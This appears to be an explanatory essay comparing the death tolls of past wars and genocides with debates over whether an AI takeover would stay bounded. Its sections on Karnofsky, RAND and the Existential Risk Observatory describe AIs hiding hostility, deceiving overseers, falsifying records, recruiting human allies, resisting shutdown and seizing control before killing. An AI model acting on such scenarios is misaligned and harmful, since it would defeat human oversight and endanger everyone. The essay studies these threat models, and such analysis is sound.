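# Why historical tyrannies, genocides and wars stayed bounded in their death toll, and whether an AI adversary would meet the same limits

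## The death tolls and what it means to call them bounded

No war, genocide or tyranny has come close to killing everyone, though by rough tallies wars alone have killed more than half a billion people over the past 2,500 years. The Second World War, the deadliest in absolute numbers, killed about 3 percent of the people then alive, and the highest figure in common use for any war of the past two thousand years is about 19 percent. Each time, the human population recovered. The reasons for this have become part of the debate about artificial intelligence. If something reliably stops any mass killing short of everyone, it might also stop an AI system that turned on people, or a dictator who commanded one, but a limit that came from the past killers themselves, such as their need for soldiers, might not.

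A catastrophe is *bounded* when it leaves most of humanity alive and able to recover, however many people it kills. Every war on record meets this low standard. Statisticians use the word differently. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, call war deaths bounded because no war can kill more people than exist, so even extinction would count as bounded in their sense. A *limit* is anything that kept a death toll below what it would otherwise have been. A *perpetrator* is a person or organisation that orders or carries out mass killing. A *mass atrocity*, as Tufts University's *Introducing the case studies* defines it, is widespread and systematic violence against civilians.

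ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, notes that one proposed threshold for a global catastrophe is 10 million deaths and another is the death of a tenth of the world's population. Most of the events in the table below killed more than 10 million people on their middle estimates, but only the oldest come near a tenth of humanity. To cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children.

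### The worst events

Deaths are in millions. The last column shows them as a share of the world population at the time, with the middle estimate first and the range in brackets.

| Event | Low | Middle | High | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Kingdoms wars, China, 184–280 | 36 | 38 | 40 | 19% (18–20%) |
| An Lushan rebellion, China, 755–763 | 8 | 13 | 36 | 5% (3–15%) |
| Mongol conquests, 1206–1368 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 10% (5–15%) |
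| Taiping war, China, 1850–1864 | 20 | 30 | 70 | 2.5% (1.7–5.8%) |
| First World War, 1914–1918 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 0.9% (0.8–1.0%) |
| Second World War, 1939–1945 | 48 | 73 | 85 | 3.2% (2.1–3.7%) |
| Famine and killing under Stalin | 6 | 9 | 20 | 0.4% (0.3–0.9%) |
| Famine under Mao, 1958–1961 | 18 | 30 | 42 | 1.0% (0.6–1.4%) |

The numbers for the Three Kingdoms, An Lushan and the two world wars come from Cirillo and Taleb, who compiled 565 conflicts from the years 1 to 2015. The other rows compare the ranges historians commonly give with rough world populations of 400 million for the Mongol period, 1.2 billion for 1850, 2.2 billion for Stalin's rule and 3 billion for 1960. The lower Soviet figures come from research in archives that opened around 1991, while the high one dates from the Cold War. The Chinese row covers only the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to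 industrialise rapidly. Political killings under Mao add some millions more. Estimates of executions in the campaign against "counterrevolutionaries" of the early 1950s range from 0.7 to 2 million, and one careful count from local annals gives 1.1 to 1.6 million deaths in the Cultural Revolution.

Two of the largest rows hardly describe single events. The Mongol conquests lasted over a century and a half and the Three Kingdoms period nearly a century, whereas the Second World War killed 73 million people in six years. Dividing the deaths from such long periods by the population of one year overstates the share killed. Cirillo and Taleb call such entries "named conflicts", labels under which historians group many separate wars. They consider splitting them into 25-year pieces, but concede that there is no reason to prefer 25 years to 17.

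### Why the old Chinese figures may be far too high

The high estimate of deaths in the Three Kingdoms period appears to come from subtracting one census from another. Han dynasty officials counted 56.5 million people in the middle of the second century, and Jin dynasty officials counted 16.2 million in 280, just after the Jin reunited the country. The difference is 40.3 million, exactly the figure in Cirillo and Taleb's table. The same subtraction gives the high estimate for the rebellion of An Lushan, a frontier general who turned on the Tang dynasty. The registers listed 52.9 million people in 755 and 16.9 million in 764, a difference of 36 million. Steven Pinker used that number in *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, his 2011 book on the decline of violence, to rank the rebellion as the worst atrocity in history relative to population.

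But these officials were counting taxpayers. A household that fled, hid, or came under a rebel governor dropped off the register just as a dead one did. The blog essay *Steven Pinker and An Lushan Revolt* (2011) collects specialists' views on this. Early in the seventh century, registered households fell from 9 million to 3 million between one dynasty and the next, which the historian Richard Guisso attributes to local authorities failing to register people rather than to mass death. After An Lushan rebelled, registered households fell from about 9 million in 755 to under 2 million in 760. David Graff, a historian of medieval Chinese warfare, explains that the court had lost the ability to enrol and tax most of the peasantry. By 764 the registers were back up to 2.9 million households. No population grows by half in four years, so at least that much of the change came from registration rather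 than births or deaths.

Pinker took the 36 million figure from the compiler Matthew White, who later cut it to 13 million. Cirillo and Taleb use 13 million as their middle estimate and warn that the true toll could be a tenth of that.

Deng (2003), in *Fact or Fiction*, rejects the discount, arguing that modern scholars discard China's official counts on little more than gut feeling. He lists 104 censuses between the years 2 and 1911, about one every fifteen years. Villagers took turns keeping the local registers, and for much of the period the state could check them against separate taxes on people and on land. Deng also argues that real populations fluctuate, so scholars who smooth the curve may be erasing real disasters. This is a fair defence of counts made in settled times, but it is weaker for the counts that matter most to death tolls, which officials made just after the state had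 broken down. Deng's own list has a gap from 157 to 263, which he attributes to political turmoil, and most of the Three Kingdoms wars fall inside it.

Modern estimates put China's true population at about 61 million in the year 200 and 38 million in 280. That fall of 23 million, or some 11 percent of the world's population, includes deaths from famine and epidemics as well as children who were never born. It is only a little over half the usual figure, but it would still be one of the worst disasters on record.

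The Mongol numbers have a similar weakness. The often-repeated toll of 40 to 60 million goes back to a 1978 atlas of world population by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. For China, they relied on the demographer John Durand, who had cautioned that the Mongol censuses were probably very incomplete. Deng attacks Durand for trusting the censuses too little and also dismisses McEvedy and Jones's Chinese figures as guesswork.

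Better records reduce the uncertainty but don't end it, partly because people disagree about which deaths to count. In the Taiping war, a Christian-inspired rebel movement fought the Qing dynasty. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) compares the usual figure of 20 million dead with about 111,000 battle deaths in a standard dataset, which covers only the later phase of the war. Hunger, disease and the killing of civilians account for most of the gap. Naked Capitalism's *Stationary Bandits, State Capacity, and the Malthusian Transition* (2018) gives 70 million, following Cao's 2001 estimate. Even the death toll under the Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, is unsettled. Tufts University reports totals of roughly 1 to 3 million, which researchers estimated by reconstructing the population, interviewing survivors and surveying mass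 graves.

Most corrections to the ancient death tolls lower them, which makes the record look more bounded but also makes 19 percent a poor benchmark. That figure relies on a tax register, so it is weak evidence that humanity has already lost a fifth of its members to war and recovered.

Cirillo and Taleb's data include no wars among the peoples of the Americas before Europeans arrived, because they lacked sources. They think it implausible that historians of Europe, Asia and Africa have overlooked a war with a million or more dead. The conflicts missing from the record are more likely to be ones that destroyed small peoples.

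### Three ways to measure a killing

The same death toll can be a large or small *population share*, depending on which population it is divided by. For Cambodia, the historian Ben Kiernan estimates an absolute toll of 1.67 million deaths, which was 21 percent of the country's population but about 0.04 percent of the world's at the time.

The Second World War killed the most people, but the wars of the Three Kingdoms killed the largest share of the world's population. Scaled to the 2015 population of 7.2 billion, Cirillo and Taleb's middle estimates are about 1.35 billion dead for the Three Kingdoms and 230 million for the Second World War. They quote Robert Epstein's objection that this kind of scaling makes the same number of deaths look like progress as the population grows. The objection has moral force, but the share of the world killed is the right measure for whether humanity survives,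 because recovery depends on how many people are left.

Death tolls can also be measured as a share of the targeted group, which shows how far killers went against people they had singled out and could reach. By this measure the record is much grimmer. Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered about 6 million Jews, who were less than 0.3 percent of the world's population but roughly two thirds of the Jews of Europe. Some smaller peoples lost an even larger share.

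### Peoples who nearly disappeared

The Dzungars were a Mongol people, numbering perhaps 600,000, who lived on the steppe in what is now northern Xinjiang. The Qing dynasty conquered them in 1755, and when they rose again the Qianlong Emperor ordered his commanders to exterminate them. Wei Yuan, a Chinese scholar writing in the 1840s, estimated that the army killed three in ten and smallpox four in ten, while two in ten fled to Russia or to the Kazakhs. The usual modern estimate of 420,000 to 480,000 deaths, or 70 to 80 percent of the population, seems to rest on proportions like these. If so, it includes deaths from smallpox as well as massacres, and it relies on an account written some eighty years later. Nobody disputes that the Dzungars ceased to exist as a power or that the emperor intended this.

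The Moriori lived on the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand. In 1835 some 900 Māori from two tribes landed there. The Moriori met in council and chose to keep their ancestral law against killing. The newcomers killed a few hundred of them and enslaved the rest. The Moriori population fell from about 1,700 in 1835 to about 100 in the early 1860s. Estimates differ on the starting population and on how many died by violence rather than from disease, overwork and despair. Moriori descendants live in New Zealand today, contrary to the old schoolbook claim that the Moriori died out. Cirillo and Taleb leave out any conflict with fewer than 3,000 dead, so their data could have excluded this one even if every Moriori had died.

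Paraguay fought Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay from 1864 to 1870. Vera Blinn Reber, a historian who revisited the numbers in the 1980s, estimated that Paraguay lost 9 to 18 percent of its population. Thomas Whigham and Barbara Potthast, using a newly found census from 1870, estimated 60 to 69 percent. The estimates differ largely because the population before the war was poorly counted. On either estimate, hunger and disease caused much of the death toll. Unlike in the other two cases, Paraguay's enemies were not trying to exterminate its people. If the higher estimate is right, Paraguay still lost most of its population in an ordinary war that its ruler would not end.

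Disease alone could be deadlier. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics brought by European colonists killed 90 percent of the indigenous population of the Americas.

So death tolls have stayed bounded as a share of humanity, but not always as a share of a particular people. Human beings have been willing to kill nearly all of a group and have sometimes been able to, so killers do not always tire or relent before the end.

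### Six limits and two kinds of AI threat

Six limits may explain why no such killing extended to the whole species. Most perpetrators wanted something narrower than universal death, such as land, obedience or the removal of one group, and could stop once they had it. Rulers died, often before they had completed their plans. No ruler could kill millions alone, so rulers depended on soldiers, guards and workers who might refuse or desert. People were spread across the Earth, and the weapons of the day could reach only some of them. Rival powers fought back and sometimes overthrew the killers, as Vietnam overthrew the Khmer Rouge in 1979. Living subjects were also useful. Mongol commanders, for example, generally offered their enemies the chance to surrender and pay tribute before attacking.

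The Moriori had almost none of this protection. They had nowhere to flee and no ally within reach, and the invaders did not need a large army to overpower them. Most Moriori survived at first because the invaders wanted slaves.

AI could contribute to mass death in two ways. An *AI adversary* is an AI system or group of systems that pursues its own aims against human opposition. An *AI-armed ruler* is a person or small group that uses AI systems in place of human followers. ÓhÉigeartaigh draws a similar line between people who use AI to wage more destructive wars and highly capable systems that escape human control. He reports that scholars link loss of control most directly to extinction, since such a system might reshape the environment without regard for whether people survived. The six limits may not apply equally to both. An AI-armed ruler may not need obedient soldiers but still grows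 old, while an AI adversary does not age and may have aims unlike any conqueror's.

Either one might achieve a *takeover*, meaning power that the rest of humanity cannot reverse. A takeover could kill few people and still not count as bounded, because the survivors might have no way to recover.

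## Three views of what the record implies for AI

Whether an AI takeover would stay bounded depends on why past catastrophes did, and people who study the question disagree about the reason. Some think humanity is hard to kill, so an AI adversary would run into the same obstacles as any army. Others think the killers' own weaknesses limited them, and expect a machine to have none of those weaknesses. A third group doubts that there was ever a real obstacle. They think nobody has killed everyone because nobody has yet had the means, and because humanity has been lucky.

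### Humanity is hard to kill

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, has made the most detailed case that real-world obstacles would protect people from an AI. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon published RAND's study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2025, and Vermeer explained it to general readers in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They supposed that people are too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed for an AI to wipe them out with any tool it might have.

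Humanity is protected by its numbers, geographic spread and adaptability. More than eight billion people are alive, so even if only a tiny fraction survived, many people would remain. Because people live on every continent and on remote islands, a single blow is unlikely to reach them all. Survivors also change how they live, by moving, hiding, quarantining themselves or finding new food.

The team set a demanding test, counting only the end of the human species and not the collapse of civilisation or the deaths of billions. They asked whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. The study therefore gives no probability of extinction. Vermeer doubts that forecasts which do, often between 0 and 10 percent by 2100, are much use to policymakers.

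They worked through three dangers that people commonly regard as existential: nuclear war, disease and a heating climate.

Nine countries hold more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, and Vermeer's team concluded that even if an AI launched every one, there would probably be survivors who could rebuild the species. There are too few warheads to hit everybody directly or to ruin all the farmland. The team also considered how an AI might cause a nuclear war. A government might give it a role in launch decisions, it might deceive the leaders who make them, or it might seize control of the weapons. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's conclusion that there is "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

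The team found disease harder to dismiss. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, and a disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000. But the team could not rule out an engineered pandemic that came closer to killing everyone it reached. An AI would then still have to infect, or kill some other way, the communities that cut themselves off once they saw what was happening. Vermeer's article calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat, while the study reports only that the team could not determine whether extinction was likely in this scenario and could not rule it out.

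In the climate scenario, the study does not count ordinary warming as an extinction threat, because people could move towards the poles. It calls deliberate heating on a far greater scale "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but does not identify a clear role for AI in it.

The findings therefore weakened the hypothesis. Dispersal protects people from bombs, and perhaps from disease, but not from a change that affects the whole planet. The authors add that an adversary could combine methods so that no single one had to be nearly perfect, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

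What reassured them was how much an AI would need in order to carry any of this out. They identified four requirements, and concluded that an AI lacking any one of them would fail:

- It would need the aim of causing extinction.
- It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories.
- It would need to persuade or trick people into helping, and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
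- It would need to keep running without people.

The last requirement sets an AI apart from past killers, who could live off the land they emptied. An AI today runs in data centres that people power, cool and repair, and The Sociable quotes the researchers as saying that if enough people died, this infrastructure "would almost certainly shut down". An AI that killed 95 percent of humanity might destroy itself before it could kill the rest, because hunting down the remaining communities would take more work after society had collapsed.

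These are serious hurdles, but most of them depend on the AI's own abilities, such as whether it can deceive people, control machinery or maintain its own power supply. Those abilities can change, unlike hurdles in the opening hypothesis such as the width of the Pacific. Vermeer concedes in Scientific American that someone could plausibly build a system with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND tells policymakers to prepare for the possibility that millions of robots already in use will be "a software update away" from serving as bodies for hostile AI. That would weaken two of the four hurdles, because the robots could operate physical systems and do the repairs.

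The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026). Axios wrote that AI would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. But some AI agents had already acted autonomously and maliciously. The report's judgment applies to one generation of models, and later ones may be better at all of these things.

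Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, defends a more general version of the argument from limits. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, he rejects the assumption that a machine with superior calculating power would gain unlimited power over physical resources and social institutions. A brilliant plan still needs electricity, chips, metal, transport and money, which people or organisations control. Even a brilliant planner needs time to build factories and run experiments, and may still lose to a rival with worse ideas but more steel.

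This is a good reply to stories in which a program becomes all-powerful overnight. It is less comforting if companies and governments give AI systems electricity, factories and money because doing so is profitable. People who fear AI can also accept that physical limits exist. Michael Nielsen, a scientist who takes the danger seriously, defines a superintelligence in *ASI existential risk* (2025) as a system that outperforms people at virtually any cognitive task and can also act in the physical world. He accepts that such a system would remain subject to physics, biology and economics. The disagreement is about whether those limits would stop an AI before it becomes able to kill everyone.

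Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development because people care about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He would instead cut nuclear arsenals, restrict the chemicals that heat the planet most, watch more closely for pandemics and fund research on AI safety. The first three would also help against human killers.

### The weaknesses belonged to the killers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI systems could defeat all of humanity combined, meaning that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He set aside why they might want to do this and asked who would win.

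Earlier writers, notably the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had imagined a superintelligence that could invent overwhelming weapons, break into computers everywhere and manipulate people at will. Karnofsky thinks this is possible, but he doesn't think the danger depends on it. He assumes only a machine that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and then estimates how many copies of it could run.

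Training an AI model takes far more computation than running it afterwards. Drawing on a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky supposed that the first human-level system would arrive around 2036, that training it would take about 10³⁰ operations, and that running one copy would take about 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computation used for training would therefore be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years. With the same computing power, the developer could run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

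The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware, and research ways to run more copies on the same hardware. Karnofsky compares the result to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. Most people would find that alarming even if the attackers were no cleverer than people on Earth.

The hardware is arriving faster than he assumed. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated that OpenAI had enough computing power for tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. A year later, a report by Jason Li listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page estimated that chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at the same time, or billions of agents if they used efficient open models. Epoch AI also finds that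 the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

By those estimates, the number of AI agents could reach Karnofsky's hundreds of millions about a decade early, but his figure was for copies that could each replace a skilled remote worker at any task and were all run by a single developer. The agents in Li's estimate are spread across the world's AI chips, which belong to competing companies and countries, so they would amount to an army only if they acted together.

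In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call this route to danger "supernumerosity", in which AI systems become powerful through numbers rather than superior intelligence. They imagine millions of human-level AIs that control weapons systems and large parts of the economy, and then enter a strategic contest with people.

Karnofsky argues that people might fail to switch off a hostile population of AIs because the AIs would hide their hostility until they could win, much as people planning a revolution avoid isolated, doomed attacks on the government. In the meantime, the AIs would look for somewhere safe to operate. They might use lies, threats or honest promises of good treatment later to recruit human allies, who could rent servers and buy property for them. They might also falsify a company's records so that machines plotting against people appeared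 to be doing profitable work. From such a base, the AIs could build up weapons and robots until people expected to lose too much by attacking them.

While an AI adversary relies on human allies, it faces one of the same limits as a conqueror, because somebody may report it or refuse to cooperate. This dependence would be brief if robots could soon take over, so the state of robotics matters more to this argument than it first appears. A ruler armed with AI would have an easier start, with an office, a treasury and an existing army. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries about this case, in which AI replaces the human enforcers whom dictators have always needed.

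Karnofsky is less convincing on another objection, that if many companies and governments have powerful AI, they might balance one another, as states have done for centuries. He replies that the balance fails if the AIs share goals with each other more than with their owners, because the contest is then between all AIs and all people. That is true, but it assumes the AIs would share goals, which is the point in dispute. Systems with similar training might well have similar goals. They might also compete, and an AI that expected to lose a later struggle with its allies would have reason to side with people now. Karnofsky also expects warning signs before an attack, but doubts that people would act on them in time. His comparison with revolutions may mislead here, because a revolution usually has supporters on both sides, whereas almost everyone would lose from an AI takeover and so have a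 motive to resist.

Cappelen and colleagues instead ask what would have to happen for humanity to survive. They find four main ways. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. Failing that, powerful AI might have goals that lead it to leave people alone, or people might reliably detect and disable systems that would not leave them alone. Human numbers, distance and adaptability are not on the list, partly because the philosophers call an AI "extremely powerful" only if it has the capabilities needed to threaten human survival. Someone who agrees with RAND's opening hypothesis could say that no AI will ever meet that definition. This would be a version of the scientific barriers scenario, which Cappelen and colleagues doubt because they expect AI to improve for a very long time and think human-level systems could be dangerous in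 large numbers.

### Control first, killing later

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that campaigns on extinction risks, responded to the RAND study within weeks. It objected that RAND had examined only three ways of killing and gave no reason why an advanced AI would use only those. It argued that predicting the methods of something much cleverer than us is a poor way to establish safety. The objection has some merit, but it would apply to any list of methods, however long, so no analysis could reassure someone who accepted it.

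Its other, better objection is that RAND asked how an AI could kill everyone directly while people remained free to hide and fight back. Conquerors seldom work this way. They show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless, take control, and then do as they wish. The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01 percent of the Dutch population of 9 million. The Netherlands then surrendered. The same share of the world's population today would be about a million people. Once in control, an AI that wanted people gone could use any method and take as long as it liked.

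If this is right, only one of RAND's four requirements, the aim of causing extinction, would remain an independent barrier for an AI in secure control. The AI would already command the physical systems and would no longer have to hide its actions. It would also have time to develop the ability to survive without people, because it could keep them alive to run the power stations while they built the machines that would replace them.

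The Dutch case is a weaker guide than the ratio suggests. The figure of 1,150 deaths covers a single raid. More than 2,000 Dutch soldiers also died in the five days of fighting, and the raid worked because a German army was already in the country and the German air force could threaten Utrecht next. Counting everyone, the campaign still killed well under a tenth of one percent of the population, so the Observatory's main point stands for the Netherlands. But the Netherlands was small and flat and faced a much stronger neighbour, so few countries could be conquered with fewer deaths. Elsewhere, control required far more killing. The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people in the same war, roughly one in seven, and did not surrender. Paraguay, on the higher estimates, lost most of its people before its war ended.

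The Dutch also surrendered because they expected to live, and most of them were right, so surrendering was sensible. An AI that meant to kill everyone could get the same result only if people misjudged its intentions, so deception would still matter until its control was complete. People who learn that submission means death have less reason to submit. In April 1943, after the Germans had deported most of the Warsaw ghetto's inhabitants to their deaths, several hundred badly armed Jewish fighters rose against the final deportations, and the Germans needed about four weeks to crush them. Open killing can therefore provoke resistance that is hard to suppress, though that resistance may come too late to save many lives.

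The occupation that followed the Dutch surrender supports both sides. Germany ruled through Dutch civil servants, police and railways, and with their help it deported and murdered about 102,000 of the country's roughly 140,000 Jews, most of them within little more than a year. A secure occupation made it easy to kill a registered and isolated minority, but the Germans had more trouble controlling everyone else. Dutch workers held mass strikes in 1941 and 1943, railway workers walked out in September 1944, and by then around 300,000 people were in hiding. The occupiers never had the secure and permanent control that the Observatory's argument requires, because they had too few people and the Allies were on their way.

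German rule in the Netherlands lasted only five years, well short of a takeover. The Observatory has shown that winning a surrender can be much easier than killing a population, which exposes a gap in RAND's study. It has not shown that surrender leads reliably to control, or that an AI could control eight billion people more easily than Germany controlled nine million. An AI with cheap surveillance, tireless guards and no enemy abroad might do so, but each of those advantages needs its own argument, because the surrender of 1940 is not evidence for any of them.

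The RAND report says that extinction is not plausible unless someone deliberately seeks it, because each of its scenarios takes sustained effort to finish off the last survivors. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports a fear that involves no such intent, in which an AI reshapes the environment for other ends. Nielsen points to colonial powers, which often destroyed indigenous populations out of indifference, because those people were in the way. If an AI's projects removed the land, water or air that people need, the last survivors would die without anyone having to look for them. The RAND report found that deliberately heating the planet could reach everyone. It concluded that this would take intent and concealment, but an AI already in control would have nothing to conceal. How many people would die if an AI took power and wanted something else entirely is a separate question, on which experts' estimates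 differ widely.

### No ceiling, only weak technology

A more pessimistic view is that nothing in the record protects us. Nielsen builds on Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the hypothesis that there may be some technology, cheap and easy to make, that could end humanity or kill more than 90 percent of it. Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin". Nobody knows of one yet, but nothing guarantees that every future discovery will be survivable. AI that speeds up science could find in years what people might have taken centuries to find, or never found.

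On this view, the danger of AI lies in the power it gives whoever uses it, so an obedient AI might be as dangerous as one that escapes human control. Past would-be destroyers often lacked competence more than motive. The leaders of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 members by the mid-1990s, tried to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. They recruited trained scientists and made several attacks with chemical and biological weapons, but the death toll was in the dozens. Nielsen worries that AI would greatly increase "the supply of apocalyptic competence".

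The usual reply is that societies fix problems as they appear, as they did when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Nielsen accepts that this has worked for thousands of inventions. He also imagines asking people in 5000 BCE about a future in which each person had a thousand times as much destructive power. They would have predicted ruin, without foreseeing the laws and institutions that people went on to build. But he doubts whether institutions can keep up when dangerous inventions come much faster.

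RAND's results give this view some unexpected support. Its researchers thought only one scenario could truly cause extinction, and they had trouble finding any role for AI in it. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that people do not need AI's help to destroy themselves. The statistics of war also support the view, because the largest wars account for so much of all war deaths that the record shows no obvious upper limit on a war's death toll. One difficulty with the view is that nobody can test whether a recipe for ruin exists without coming close to finding one. Nielsen admits that the subject is still at the stage of toy models. He compares it to the early twentieth century, when Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström, both leading scientists, reached opposite conclusions about carbon dioxide and the climate because they trusted different simple models.

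### Where the views part

Much of the argument depends on whether an AI would have to kill people who were still free to resist. RAND assumed that it would, in which case human numbers and distance matter a great deal. They matter much less if an AI could first win irreversible control. The two sides also differ on which outcome they are trying to rule out. Cappelen and colleagues distinguish between extinction, near-extinction, losing the ability to make meaningful choices, and losing only political control, and they do not count the last as an existential catastrophe. The Observatory treats the loss of political control as the decisive event, because everything after it depends on the AI's goals.

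An AI might exterminate people without having that as its goal, if it pursued some other goal strongly enough. If past killers stopped because killing no longer served their aims, an AI with different aims might not stop at the same point.

Past rulers all needed other people throughout their lives. An AI adversary might need people only until robots could run the mines, factories and power stations, and a human ruler armed with AI might need fewer of them every year.

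It is also unclear whether AIs would side with each other. If they did, Karnofsky's numbers would be frightening. But rival AIs might instead check one another as rival states have done, which could either protect people or leave them caught in the middle.

The last disagreement is about how much the past can tell us. People who think the world is hard to destroy see thousands of years of survival as evidence of its resilience, while Nielsen sees them mostly as a record of what people could not yet do. Historians can investigate part of this dispute by studying why each past catastrophe ended. It matters whether the killers had finished, had died, had met a stronger enemy or could not reach anyone else.

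## Whether war deaths have a ceiling

If something reliably stopped wars before they killed everyone, the death tolls might show it. Wars would become steadily rarer as they got larger, and above some size there would be none, or far fewer than expected from the trend among smaller wars. Researchers have studied this pattern since the 1940s, when the English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson began publishing statistics on what he called deadly quarrels. They have found no clear ceiling, but there have been so few very large wars that one could exist without showing up in the data.

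### How a power law works

Most everyday measurements stay close to their average. Nobody is even twice as tall as the average person. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines Americans who keep their real average height but whose heights follow a power law, the pattern Richardson saw in wars. About 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Measuring them one at a time would produce long runs of tiny heights and then a giant one that changed the average.

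The standard dataset lists 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Nearly half of them killed fewer than 7,100 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million. This distribution has a *heavy tail*, meaning that a few huge events account for much of the total and still larger ones cannot be ruled out. The *tail exponent*, α, measures how fast events become rarer as they grow larger, and a lower α means a heavier tail. The chance that a war kills at least x people is proportional to x^(−α).

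Cirillo and Taleb found a tail exponent of about 0.63 for conflicts scaled to the modern population. With an exponent of 0.63, wars at least ten times as deadly are rarer by a factor of 10^0.63, or about 4.3. Out of 1,000 wars that each kill at least 100,000 people, roughly 234 would kill at least a million, 55 at least ten million, 13 at least a hundred million and 3 at least a billion. With an exponent of 2, they would be a hundred times rarer, and only ten of the same 1,000 wars would kill at least a million.

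The low exponent also explains why the largest wars dominate the total. Wars ten times deadlier are only 4.3 times rarer, so each tenfold step up in size adds, on average, more than twice as many deaths as the step below. If this pattern continued without limit, the average death toll of a war would be infinite, as it is for any tail exponent of 1 or lower.

Estimates for wars are generally below 1. (Many papers report a number exactly 1 higher because they describe the chance of a war of a given size rather than of at least that size.) Clauset got 0.53 from the 51 largest wars in the standard dataset. Rani Martin, who reviewed seven studies, found values from 0.35 to 0.74. The estimate depends a good deal on the method. From the same list of wars between 1816 and 1980, Roberts and Turcotte got 0.4 and Mark Newman got 0.8. A war a thousand times larger is about 16 times rarer if the value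 is 0.4 and about 250 times rarer if it is 0.8.

### Building in the ceiling

Cirillo and Taleb tried to deal with the infinite average. They scaled the death tolls of their 565 conflicts to the 2015 world population of 7.2 billion and kept the conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths. They then fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, which approximates the far tail of a very wide class of distributions. Its shape parameter, which is 1 divided by the tail exponent, was about 1.5 for the raw death tolls and 1.59 for the scaled ones. These correspond to tail exponents of 0.67 and 0.63.

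A shape parameter of 1 or more implies an infinite average death toll, which is impossible because no war can kill more people than are alive. If the average were infinite, they point out, human extinction would be only a matter of time, and an average calculated from any list of past wars would be meaningless.

Their solution was to stretch the scale. They replaced each death toll Y with a new number Z, using the formula

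Z = L − H × ln((H − Y) / (H − L))

where L is the lower threshold, H is the world population and ln is the natural logarithm. For most wars this changes very little. The Second World War, at 230 million scaled deaths, becomes about 234 million. A war that killed half of humanity would go from 3.6 billion to about 5 billion, and one that killed 99 percent would become about 33 billion. A war that killed everyone would become infinite. The stretched numbers have no upper limit, so it is legitimate to fit an unlimited curve to them. Converting that curve back to real deaths gives a distribution that never passes 7.2 billion and has a finite average.

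That average is about 36.9 million deaths for conflicts above the threshold, while the plain average of the conflicts in the sample is 17.7 million. The sample average is lower because a list of a few hundred wars will probably miss the largest ones that the same process could produce, and those account for much of the true average. Raising the population to 9 billion raises the estimate only to 40.4 million. Cirillo and Taleb also deleted up to a tenth of the larger conflicts at random, 100,000 times over, and the shape parameter stayed above 1 in more than 99 percent of the trials. Doubts about individual death tolls, such as those for old Chinese conflicts, therefore make little difference to the shape of the tail.

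The method assumes a ceiling at 100 percent of humanity, and the data could not reveal a lower one. Cirillo and Taleb note that a curve with a distant limit looks almost the same as one without a limit until deaths come close to it. If the limit were set at half of humanity, the method would convert the Second World War's death toll to about 238 million instead of 234 million, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in the toll itself. Taken at face value, their fitted curve implies that roughly one conflict in 1,100 above the threshold would kill at least 95 percent of humanity. They do not give this figure, and it is unreliable because even the deadliest conflict in their data, whose toll is doubtful, killed 19 percent.

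They also doubt that any ceiling has stayed the same over time. A war in ancient Italy could affect Gaul but not Australia, while they think a conflict in the Middle East today could start a world war. Two thousand years of data therefore mix periods when no war could have reached everyone with a period when one perhaps could.

### The chance of a war that kills everyone

In the 2019 book *Only the Dead*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a power law to battle deaths. On that curve, any given war has a 1 in 200 chance of causing at least twice as many battle deaths as the Second World War (about 33 million) and a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people. The second toll is about 240 times larger than the first but only 17 times less likely.

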